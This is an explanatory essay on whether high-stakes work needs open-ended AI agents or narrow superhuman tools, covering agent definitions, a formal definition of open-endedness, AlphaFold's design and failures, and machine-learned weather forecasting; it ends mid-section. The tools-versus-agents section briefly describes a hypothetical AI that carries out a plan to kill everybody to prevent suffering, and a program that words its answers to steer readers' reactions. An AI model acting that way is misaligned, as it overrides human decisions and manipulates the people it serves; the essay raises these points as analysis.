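# Do high-stakes applications need open-ended AI systems, or are narrow superhuman optimizers enough?

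## The question and the terms it depends on

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human at one task and do nothing else. The usual example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Its developers chose both the problem and the measure of success, which is how closely a predicted structure matches the one experimenters find in the laboratory. A biologist submits a sequence, AlphaFold returns a structure, and the biologist decides what to do with it.

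Other systems get far more latitude. For example, a chemist might give a research agent the loose assignment of finding out why a catalyst stops working after a few days. The agent reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment on automated equipment, and chooses the next experiment based on the result. A month later it may be pursuing a question the chemist never asked, and nobody specified in advance what would count as good work.

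People disagree about whether high-stakes applications need open-ended AI systems. Some hold that narrow superhuman systems are enough when human scientists, engineers and doctors use them. Others hold that no one can specify in advance how to measure success on the most valuable problems, so solving them requires systems that keep producing things their makers did not foresee. Part of this disagreement is factual, and part comes from how people use the terms, mainly two of them.

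### Senses of "high-stakes" and of "need"

An application can be high-stakes because errors cause severe harm, as in setting a drug dose or balancing a power grid, or because the possible benefit is very large, as in the search for a new class of antibiotics. A search program that proposes a thousand useless molecules and one good antibiotic is a success, since testing a useless molecule takes only a few days in the lab. A grid controller that failed as often would cause widespread blackouts. The large benefits possible in drug discovery are therefore no reason to put an open-ended system in charge of a grid, and accidents on live networks are weak evidence about using such a system to propose molecules. Some projects are high-stakes in both ways, at different stages. A mistake in a vaccine design does little harm in a lab dish but can do severe harm once a million people have received the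 vaccine, and a developer can use different kinds of systems at those two stages.

"Need" can mean three things here. The strongest claim is *impossible otherwise*, meaning that no narrow system would reach the result, whatever help people gave it. A weaker claim is *much slower otherwise*. The third, *uncompetitive otherwise*, is about rivals. Narrow systems might do the job perfectly well, but anyone who relied on them would lose to someone who did not.

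Writers on the subject move between these claims. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) calls open-ended discovery key to problems that no specified objective will solve, which is the "impossible otherwise" claim. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues mainly that systems which act will beat systems which only advise ("uncompetitive otherwise"), and adds that they will also learn from less data and computation ("much slower otherwise"). *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is the source of the formal definition of open-endedness below. It argues that a model learning passively from a fixed body of human data is unlikely to become open-ended. It expressly declines to say that a suitable body of data is impossible, only that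 nobody is likely to collect it efficiently in advance, so despite the word "essential" in the title, this argument supports only "much slower otherwise".

### Objectives, tools and agents

An objective is a measure of success that a computer can evaluate. An optimizer is a process that searches for whatever scores best on an objective. Training a neural network, which adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, is one example. An objective is fixed when people set it before training or search and the system does not change it. A narrow optimizer is a system built to score well on a fixed objective in one domain, and AlphaFold is a clear example. The catalyst agent does not fit this definition well because part of its job is deciding what to work on next. Self-direction is the degree to which a system, rather than a person, makes such decisions. Most research agents of this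 kind contain a foundation model, which is a large network that has learned from very broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

"Agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence in completing a task for the user, whereas Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and its own use of software tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. A much stricter definition from 2023 requires the system's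 actions to contribute consistently to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behavior in advance. The sense that matters for this question lies between the two. An agent takes a sequence of actions toward a goal, whether or not it chose that goal, without a person carrying out each step.

The contrast between agents and tools goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it took for granted that such an AI would be an agent. In his description, tools and agents both first calculate which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The tool then displays the calculation in a form people can use, showing *A*, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and the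 other actions that scored well. The agent instead executes *A*.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it. *Tools versus agents*, a later discussion of Karnofsky's post, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, whose candidate plans may include killing everybody as well as curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person reads the list and rejects the plan to kill everybody, whereas an agent carries out whichever plan scored higher.

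Karnofsky claims that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, so anything they could build as an agent could also be built as a tool, and the tool would be far safer. He answers the objection that a system must act to gather data by saying that a tool takes its data set as given. If more data would help, the tool can report which data and why, and leave people to collect it. In the catalyst example, a tool version of the research agent would propose each experiment and wait for the chemist to run it. It might be just as inventive, but it would certainly be slower.

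Gwern makes two observations that blur the distinction between tools and agents without destroying it. Agents include tools as a special case, because an agent can always abstain from every action except communicating. A tool's output also changes the world whenever people follow it. If enough drivers take the recommended route, the traffic on that route is no longer what the program assumed. Karnofsky's second instruction also has an unstated condition, that the display must stay outside the maximization. If a program chose its wording according to how readers would react, and that reaction fed into the score, displaying the answer would itself be an action in pursuit of *P*. The distinction was also clearer for the software of 2012 than it is for today's. A language model that runs code, reads the output and chooses what to run next is acting during its calculation, so a programmer who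 wants only the calculation must decide which of those actions to allow.

A tool need not be narrow either. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre's essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability), lists AlphaFold under "narrow AI", meaning AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. Its separate category of "Tool AI" includes both narrow and general-purpose systems, provided that people keep control and make the decisions. So a person who says that tools are enough has not necessarily agreed that narrow systems are enough.

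### Narrow and superhuman

"Narrow" has usually described a system's range of functions, not its level of skill. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes narrow AI as performing particular functions at human level or better. To separate range from skill, researchers most often cite the grid in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Its columns give breadth, either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Its rows give performance compared with people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

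Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI", along with the chess program Stockfish and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games. They call the general category at the same level "artificial superintelligence", and in 2023 it was empty. *From AGI to ASI*, a report of June 2026, likewise excludes AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo from superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo only "Exceptional", one level lower, while Hughes and colleagues cite their framework in calling it a narrow superhuman system, but this discrepancy matters little here. Breadth is harder to define than skill, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks, and how many of them, a system must master to count as general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, states that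 existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. In their view, greater capability makes the higher levels available but doesn't force anyone to choose them. They give protein folding as an example of the "expert" level, where the AI drives the interaction and people supply guidance, but by Karnofsky's test AlphaFold is a plain tool because it doesn't act on anything. The classifications differ because Morris and colleagues grade how much of the intellectual work the AI takes over, and a system can take over nearly all of it while a person still makes every decision about what to do next.

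### What makes a system open-ended

People had talked for decades about open-ended processes, especially biological evolution, without agreeing on what "open-ended" meant. Hughes and colleagues offer a definition that is testable in principle. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, proofs, programs or anything else that can be examined. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts. The observer's loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), is the size of the error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing only the first *t* artifacts, and E is the average over whatever is random in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets two conditions.

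*Novelty*: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

*Learnability*: for every *T*, and every *t* and *t*′ with *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, then for any later artifact, there is an even later one that is harder for her to predict. Learnability means that each extra artifact she studies improves her predictions of later ones.

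| Expected loss on: | Artifact 20 | Artifact 40 | Artifact 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after seeing 10 artifacts | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| after seeing 15 artifacts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The rows show novelty. After seeing 10 artifacts, the observer expects a higher loss on artifact 40 than on artifact 20, and a higher loss still on artifact 80. The same holds after 15. The columns show learnability. Seeing five more artifacts cuts the loss from 1.0 to 0.8 on artifact 20, from 1.6 to 1.3 on artifact 40, and from 2.3 to 2.0 on artifact 80. If the last figure were 2.5 instead of 2.0, learnability would fail, because the five extra artifacts would have made her worse at predicting artifact 80. If instead the top row stayed at 1.6 from artifact 40 onward, novelty would fail. Six numbers cannot establish that a real system is open-ended, because each artifact must be followed by a harder one, without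 end. Real data would also rarely show a loss that falls at every step, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that requires only that an increase be improbable.

Unpredictability alone does not make a system open-ended, as a screen of random noise shows. Suppose that each dot on the screen takes one of 256 equally likely shades, and that an observer's loss is the number of bits needed to record what she failed to predict. Once she learns that no shade is favored, she loses 8 bits per dot on every frame and cannot do better. All the frames come from the same distribution, so later frames are no harder in expectation than earlier ones, and the novelty condition fails. Now suppose that someone occasionally switches the screen to a channel with a new, arbitrary pattern. Each change may surprise the observer, but the old channels give no clue to the next one, so her predictions do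 not improve and the learnability condition fails.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In the paper's example, a mouse cannot learn from a series of aircraft designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them. The loss measure represents what the observer cares about, so the definition needs no separate notion of interestingness. The observer must choose this measure before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise she could call any system open-ended by choosing a measure that ignores its output and scores her own inventions instead. A system can also be open-ended over a month but no longer open-ended after a year, and the paper calls such a system finitely open-ended.

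For people, then, a system is open-ended only as long as they can learn from it. If its outputs kept improving after human experts could no longer understand them, it would no longer count as open-ended, even though it was becoming more capable.

Neither condition requires a system to be useful, safe or correct. Hughes and colleagues concede that coverage isn't guaranteed either, and their example is relevant wherever errors do serious harm. Researchers used an adversarial search to find ways of beating reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go, even though long training through self-play had made these programs stronger than professionals. Some of the winning strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

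### AlphaGo, language models and AlphaFold

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended. The artifacts are the successive policies, or rules for choosing a move, that AlphaGo produced in training, much of which it spent playing against itself. Human experts found the later policies surprising and could learn from them, but AlphaGo still produced policies that beat players who had done so. Its domain is a single board game with rules that people invented, and its objective is fixed as winning.

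This fits poorly with a common description of open-ended AI. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same formal definition, yet they contrast open-ended AI with systems that optimize fixed objectives, and say that it adapts without an explicit goal. But AlphaGo had an explicit goal. Under the formal definition, a system with a fixed objective can still be open-ended, so Sheth and colleagues are describing a subclass of open-ended systems that are also largely self-directed. Their claim that real systems lie along a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones is more defensible.

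AdA, another DeepMind system, falls in the middle of the continuum. It is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and an automatic curriculum picks the tasks it can learn most from. Its growing abilities are both novel and learnable to a human observer, but the novelty begins to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the task space and the size of the network are limited. AdA is therefore finitely open-ended. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, has a similar limit.

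Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended. If a model could learn the distribution of its data, an observer could in principle learn it too, and after that only noise would surprise her. They add two caveats. Developers periodically retrain these models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people, so the data are not strictly fixed. A model also responds to whatever is in its context (the text it is working on), which could in principle let it recombine ideas without limit if something outside the model checked the results.

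The caveats do not address the paper's use of different observers for AlphaGo and foundation models. AlphaGo counts as open-ended relative to human experts, while foundation models do not count relative to an observer who can model their entire training data, which no human can do. If the ideal observer judges both, AlphaGo fails too, since the paper itself notes that an oracle who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero. If a human reader judges both, a language model may look open-ended for a long time, as would an endless course of Wikipedia articles, until the reader's memory fills up. The paper responds that in a narrower domain, such as planning, even people can see that the models fail to generate solutions that are both new and correct. That is an empirical claim about the models of 2024 and is now dated, but the logical point about fixed data still holds.

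Hughes and colleagues do not classify AlphaFold, so whether it counts as open-ended has to be inferred. It learned chiefly from structures that experimenters had already determined, and it does not change in use. The argument about fixed datasets should therefore apply to it. An observer who had modeled the relation between sequence and structure as well as AlphaFold has would find its later predictions no harder to anticipate than its earlier ones. Individual predictions might surprise a biologist for years, but that resembles the case of the reader working through Wikipedia. On the most natural reading, AlphaFold is not open-ended. The search that produced AlphaGo's policies is open-ended, but by the same reasoning a copy of AlphaGo that has stopped training and only plays is not.

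### Four dimensions

The words "narrow" and "open-ended" have been used for four separate questions: how broad the domain is, who sets the objective, whether the system acts or only reports, and whether it keeps producing novelty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use four dimensions to profile AI agents, including AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car, but theirs are autonomy, efficacy (roughly, power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality. Generality is the same as breadth of domain, and autonomy and efficacy both relate to whether a system acts. A goal's complexity does not show who chose it, since a person can give a system a very complicated one. Their list has no counterpart to persistent novelty, which is reasonable because a system can be fully an agent without ever producing anything new.

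In the table below, the novelty judgments for AlphaGo, AdA and the language model come from Hughes and colleagues. The other placements are inferences from the definitions above.

| System | Breadth of domain | Who sets the objective | Does it act? | Does novelty persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold in use | One task | People | No | No |
| Waymo self-driving car | One task | People | Yes, on public roads | No |
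| AlphaGo in training | One game | People | Yes, within the game | Yes, for human experts |
| AdA in training | Many tasks in one simulated world | People set the scoring; an automatic curriculum picks the tasks | Yes, in simulation | For about a month |
| Language model with fixed training data, answering questions | Very broad | People | No | No, for an observer who can model the data |
| The catalyst research agent | One field, with excursions | People set the aim; the system picks the subgoals | Yes, in the laboratory | Unsettled |

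A system's place on one dimension does not fix its place on another. In the table, AlphaFold and the Waymo car differ only in that the car acts, and AlphaGo in training and AlphaGo in a match differ only in novelty. In practice, the properties tend to cluster, because developers give broad systems more freedom to act, and a system that acts can gather the fresh data that novelty depends on.

Someone who says narrow systems are enough may be rejecting any of several things: breadth, self-chosen goals, action without a person involved at each step, or a search whose results nobody can predict. A self-driving car accident is evidence against unsupervised action, but not against persistent novelty. AlphaGo's training is a counterexample to the claim that novelty requires breadth, because it was both narrow and open-ended. A language model that only answers questions from what it learned once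 in training is neither.

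## How AlphaFold became superhuman at one task

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. The paper describes AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the system famous.

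Christian Anfinsen's 1961 refolding experiment gave biologists reason to think that a protein's amino acid sequence encodes its shape. How the protein finds that shape was harder to understand. A chain of 100 amino acids trying shapes at random would need about 10^52 years to find the right one, yet most small proteins fold within seconds. This puzzle is known as Levinthal's paradox. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) distinguish it from the questions of which physical forces drive folding and what the final shape will be. AlphaFold 2 answers only the last question. They compare it to a powerful new experimental technique that gives biologists a protein's structure without explaining how the chain folded.

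### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts from the sequence of one protein and searches databases for its evolutionary relatives, which are similar proteins in other organisms. It lines these sequences up in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. The table contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose position 20 is positively charged and position 85 negatively charged in most of the relatives, and wherever one charge has flipped, the other has flipped too. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because otherwise a change at one would not need a matching change at the other. AlphaFold 2 can also use the structure of a close relative if experimenters have already solved it.

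A neural network called the Evoformer then updates two arrays. One holds the table of relatives, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues (amino acids in the chain) that describes how the two are related in space. Each of the network's 48 blocks uses each array to update the other. The entries in the pair array also have to be consistent with each other. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair.

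The structure module turns this information into 3D positions for the protein's atoms. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and it starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. Over several rounds it moves and rotates each residue without forcing neighbors to stay joined, so it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it. When Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate structures, they found that the network reached a stable structure for some proteins within the first few layers but kept rearranging a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus through nearly all of its layers.

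Training adjusts the network to reduce an error, or loss, that compares its prediction with the experimental structure. The main loss looks at the protein from the position of each residue in turn. Say that residue *k* has predicted position *t*ₖ and orientation *R*ₖ, that atom *i* has predicted position *x*ᵢ, and that a star marks the corresponding experimental value. The error for this residue and atom is

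*d*(*k*, *i*) = ‖ *R*ₖ⁻¹(*x*ᵢ − *t*ₖ) − *R**ₖ⁻¹(*x**ᵢ − *t**ₖ) ‖

This is the distance between the atom's predicted position and its real position, each as seen from residue *k*. The loss averages these distances over all residues and atoms, with a cap on large ones. A simpler loss could compare only the distances between atoms, but those are the same in a protein and its mirror image, so it would score both the same. AlphaFold's loss differs between the two because, as seen from a residue, the mirror image's atoms are on the wrong side.

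The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Because these were limited, Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, kept the highest-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 thus produced some of its own training examples, but its developers decided how, and the system never changed the loss. Its objective was therefore fixed in the sense defined earlier.

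A small additional network estimates how accurate the prediction is at each residue. It was trained to predict a score that measures how well the predicted distances to nearby atoms match those found by experiment. The estimate, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone is generally right, and above 90, the prediction is likely to agree closely with experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, average accuracy rose almost one for one with the estimate, with a correlation of 0.76.

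### The 2020 blind test

Since 1994, structural biologists have tested prediction methods every two years in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organizers collect structures that experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants get only the sequences, so they cannot have trained on the answers.

The main CASP score is GDT_TS. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, it averages the percentages of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of its true position. A prediction with 70%, 88%, 96% and 100% of its residues within those limits would score 88.5. As a rule of thumb, Bouatta and colleagues take a score of 70 to mean that the overall fold is right, and a score above 95 to mean that the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

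In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, it usually scored above 80 on the hardest targets, while the second-best predictions were below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said at the time that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each group's predictions scored above the average entry across 92 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). In CASP's published results table, *14th Community Wide Experiment*, AlphaFold 2 has 244.0 points and the runner-up, a group called BAKER, has 90.8.

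Jumper and colleagues also report a median error in backbone position of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. Bouatta and colleagues give a median of about 1.6 Å for AlphaFold 2, presumably because they leave nothing out. The targets were single proteins or domains, and three of the five on which AlphaFold 2 did badly were parts of larger complexes.

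"Superhuman" has a slightly unusual meaning here, because nobody can work out a protein's structure just by looking at its sequence. BAKER was one of the groups whose members could add their own judgment to the computer's output, so AlphaFold 2 beat experts who were using software. It did not beat experimenters, because predictions were scored against the structures they had determined.

### What people supplied

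DeepMind's researchers chose the problem, designed the network around what biologists already knew about protein geometry and evolution, and wrote the loss function. Experimenters had spent decades producing the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. Sequencing projects, many of them on microbes in soil and seawater, supplied the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. Jumper and colleagues measured how much these sequences mattered by rerunning AlphaFold on the CASP14 proteins without two of the large databases. The mean score fell by 6.1 points, with most proteins' scores hardly changing and a few falling by more than 20. CASP provided a public test that showed which methods worked.

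People also decide what to do with a prediction. A crystallographer may use a predicted structure as a first guess when interpreting X-ray data from a protein crystal. If the guess is wrong, it will usually fit the data badly, and the crystallographer can discard it. A chemist who designs a drug around the same prediction may not discover an error until much later. AlphaFold's output is the same in both cases, so the user has to judge how much checking it needs.

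### When a fixed objective is enough

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis (2024) says a problem suited to this kind of AI should have a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function to optimize, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He describes the general method as learning a model of an environment and using it to guide a search toward a high score, and he thinks many scientific problems fit.

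The large search space is a reason to use machine learning at all, because an ordinary program could check every possibility in a small one. The score matters because training has to calculate an error millions of times without human judgment. The network also needs examples to learn from. AlphaGo could generate as many games as it needed, because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator. Simulating the physics of protein folding is so slow that, when AlphaFold 2 appeared, it had worked only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 residues. AlphaFold 2 had to learn from stored experimental results instead.

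RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, shows what happens when data are scarce. It folds into complicated shapes, as proteins do, and CASP scores predictions of them in much the same way. In 2021, Bouatta and colleagues wondered whether AlphaFold's approach would carry over to RNA. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report results for the 42 RNA targets in CASP16, the 2024 round, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). When there was no related structure to copy from, almost every prediction was poor, and the neural networks did no better than older methods. They think the most likely reason is the shortage of known structures. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. They allow that RNA may also be harder to predict for chemical reasons, so this is an imperfect test of the data condition, though the closest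 available.

Choosing which disease mechanism to study meets none of the conditions. A laboratory working on Alzheimer's disease, for example, might have to choose between studying protein deposits, inflammation and the blood supply to the brain. These options are few, loosely described and likely to change as people learn more, so the laboratory has no large, well-defined set of candidates to search. No formula gives the value of a choice. That value may become clear only after twenty years, and it will depend on what other laboratories find in the meantime. The data are also poor, because scientists rarely learn what would have happened if they had studied something else, and nobody can simulate the next two decades of medical research.

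The laboratory could invent a score, such as the number of drug candidates that each mechanism yields within five years, and train a computer to predict it. But mechanisms that many groups already study would score well simply because of that attention, so the laboratory would end up choosing what is already popular. Bouatta and colleagues point out that a well-defined objective like the one for protein structures is unusual in biology. In the same lecture, Hassabis conjectures that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature, but even if this is true, someone still has to decide which patterns are worth modeling.

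### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold's errors suggest that the score must also measure what the user wants to know. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. For a protein with one stable shape, that is usually what a biologist wants, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge that predictions for most single proteins are now about as close to experiment as experimental error allows. AlphaFold has done less well on other questions.

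Many proteins move between several shapes as they work. CASP16 had ten targets of this kind, some including DNA or RNA, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Teams accurately predicted a shape new to experimenters in only one case.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested whether its predictions respond to changes in the sequence. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in each of 200 proteins, choosing replacements meant to do as much damage as possible, and compared each new prediction with the original. With 40% of the residues replaced, the predictions for single-chain proteins still had the same overall fold on average. The same happened with 15 proteins known to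 switch between two folds, even though the changes targeted the regions that control the switch.

Nobody made these mutated proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown. Real proteins do tolerate some changes, but it is hard to believe that they would tolerate this many harmful ones. The table of evolutionary relatives may be part of the explanation. A search with a damaged sequence can return much the same relatives as before, which still indicate the original shape. ESMFold, a less accurate program that doesn't use such a table, changed its predictions after far fewer mutations.

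Some stretches of protein, called disordered regions, have no settled shape, so any single structure for them is misleading. An accurate description lists the shapes a region takes and the share of time it spends in each. CASP16 tested a small version of this problem with a flexible six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental measurement, although the assessors were not sure how much of the mismatch came from the experiments. A six-residue link is much simpler than the long disordered regions found in many human proteins.

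**Binding that violates physics.** *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. All four put the ATP in roughly the right place. Masters and colleagues then changed the 11 residues that hold it there. They first replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. Two programs still put the ATP entirely inside, and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. When they instead replaced each residue with a very different one, all four programs kept the ATP in its old position.

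They checked these results with a physical simulation, in which the ATP was bound to the normal protein 61% of the time and never bound to either altered version. In a gentler test, they replaced the 11 residues with glycine, the smallest amino acid. The programs again left the ATP in the pocket, but it also stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so leaving it there was not clearly a mistake.

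AlphaFold 3 does better on the more ordinary problems that drug chemists usually work on, which involve intact binding sites. In CASP16 it placed drug-like molecules more accurately than any competing group, with a median error just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues still consider only about half of these predictions accurate enough for a chemist deciding what to make next. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets. Entrants predicted poorly how strongly the molecules bind, and they did no better when given the correct structures.

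### Whether the confidence score gives warning

AlphaFold's confidence score is a good guide to accuracy for single proteins with a stable shape. In one part of CASP16, entrants had to pick the best of about 8,000 predicted structures for each protein. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence estimates worked better than any independent method, and the chosen structure was typically about 0.02 worse than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

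Feldman and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They had each program produce five structures per protein and found that AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate one first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. These mistakes usually mattered little because the five structures were mostly very similar. Choosing the wrong one lowered accuracy by about 0.01 on average, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The occasional much larger losses, especially for complexes of several chains, are a more serious problem.

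The score also helps identify disordered regions, which tend to get low values. Coordinates in a long stretch below 50 are unreliable, and the score does not show which shapes the region takes. AlphaFold 2 often gave confident but implausible structures for artificial, highly repetitive sequences. AlphaFold 3 produces such structures less often and with less confidence, according to *AlphaFold3*, a 2025 review.

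AlphaFold 3's confidence scores can stay high even when a sequence is badly damaged. The model gives each whole structure a ranking score, and users commonly treat 0.6 or more as high confidence. When Feldman and colleagues replaced a fifth of the residues with harmful ones, the average score was still 0.62. It fell below 0.6 only when they replaced 40%. The score for fold-switching proteins also stayed high up to that point.

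Feldman and colleagues think that the score partly measures how familiar a protein is. It was higher when the training data contained a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.39 for single chains. This correlation does not show that the score is faulty, because AlphaFold 3 may be more accurate on familiar shapes, in which case a reliable estimate of its accuracy should also be higher for them. The mutation tests are better evidence of a fault, because the score stays high in those tests when it probably should not.

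The confidence score hardly helps in judging predictions of binding. Masters and colleagues repeated their three alterations on 285 complexes of a protein with a small molecule. Among those with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly in 78% when the binding site was intact, and still put it in the same place in 42% to 52% after the site was altered.

These results make sense because the confidence score estimates how well a prediction would match an experimental structure, and AlphaFold learned to make that estimate mostly from natural, stable proteins. If a protein has two shapes and AlphaFold predicts one of them accurately, a high score is correct but gives no information about the other shape. If someone has altered the protein in a way that would not occur in nature, the score is an extrapolation. A user who needs to know about the other shape or the altered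 protein needs other evidence. Masters and colleagues recommend checking a predicted complex with physical simulations or laboratory data before using it to design a drug.

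## What narrow systems have delivered where errors are costly

A wrong AlphaFold structure usually wastes some of a laboratory's time, but a wrong hurricane forecast can leave a town without warning, and a patient may die if a radiologist misses a tumor. People who think narrow systems are enough often claim that these systems already provide most of AI's value in safety-critical work. Weather forecasting, aircraft collision avoidance, breast cancer screening and the control of fusion plasma are good tests of this claim, because in each, people fixed the objective in advance and others can check the results.

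### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve physical equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Machine-learned models instead learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours. Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022) reports better results than the most accurate conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its later model, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023), produces ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. GenCast beat the leading conventional ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

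That leading ensemble belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has since put its own machine-learned model, AIFS, into daily use. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that makes single forecasts, in operation since February 2025. ECMWF first trained the model to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, using records from 1979 to 2022. It then trained the model to forecast up to three days ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one processor.

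AIFS is trained on a fixed objective, the mean squared error, with weights that the developers chose for each variable and height. This objective is known to smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighboring towns, and the data don't indicate which. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and otherwise has a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, for an average of 400. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favors the second forecast, although it describes weather that cannot happen. Moldovan and colleagues report this kind of smoothing, and the version of AIFS before the operational one forecast heavy rain too rarely.

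ECMWF's ensemble version uses a different objective, the continuous ranked probability score. For ensemble members *x*ᵢ and the observed value *y*, it is

CRPS = mean |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − ½ mean |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

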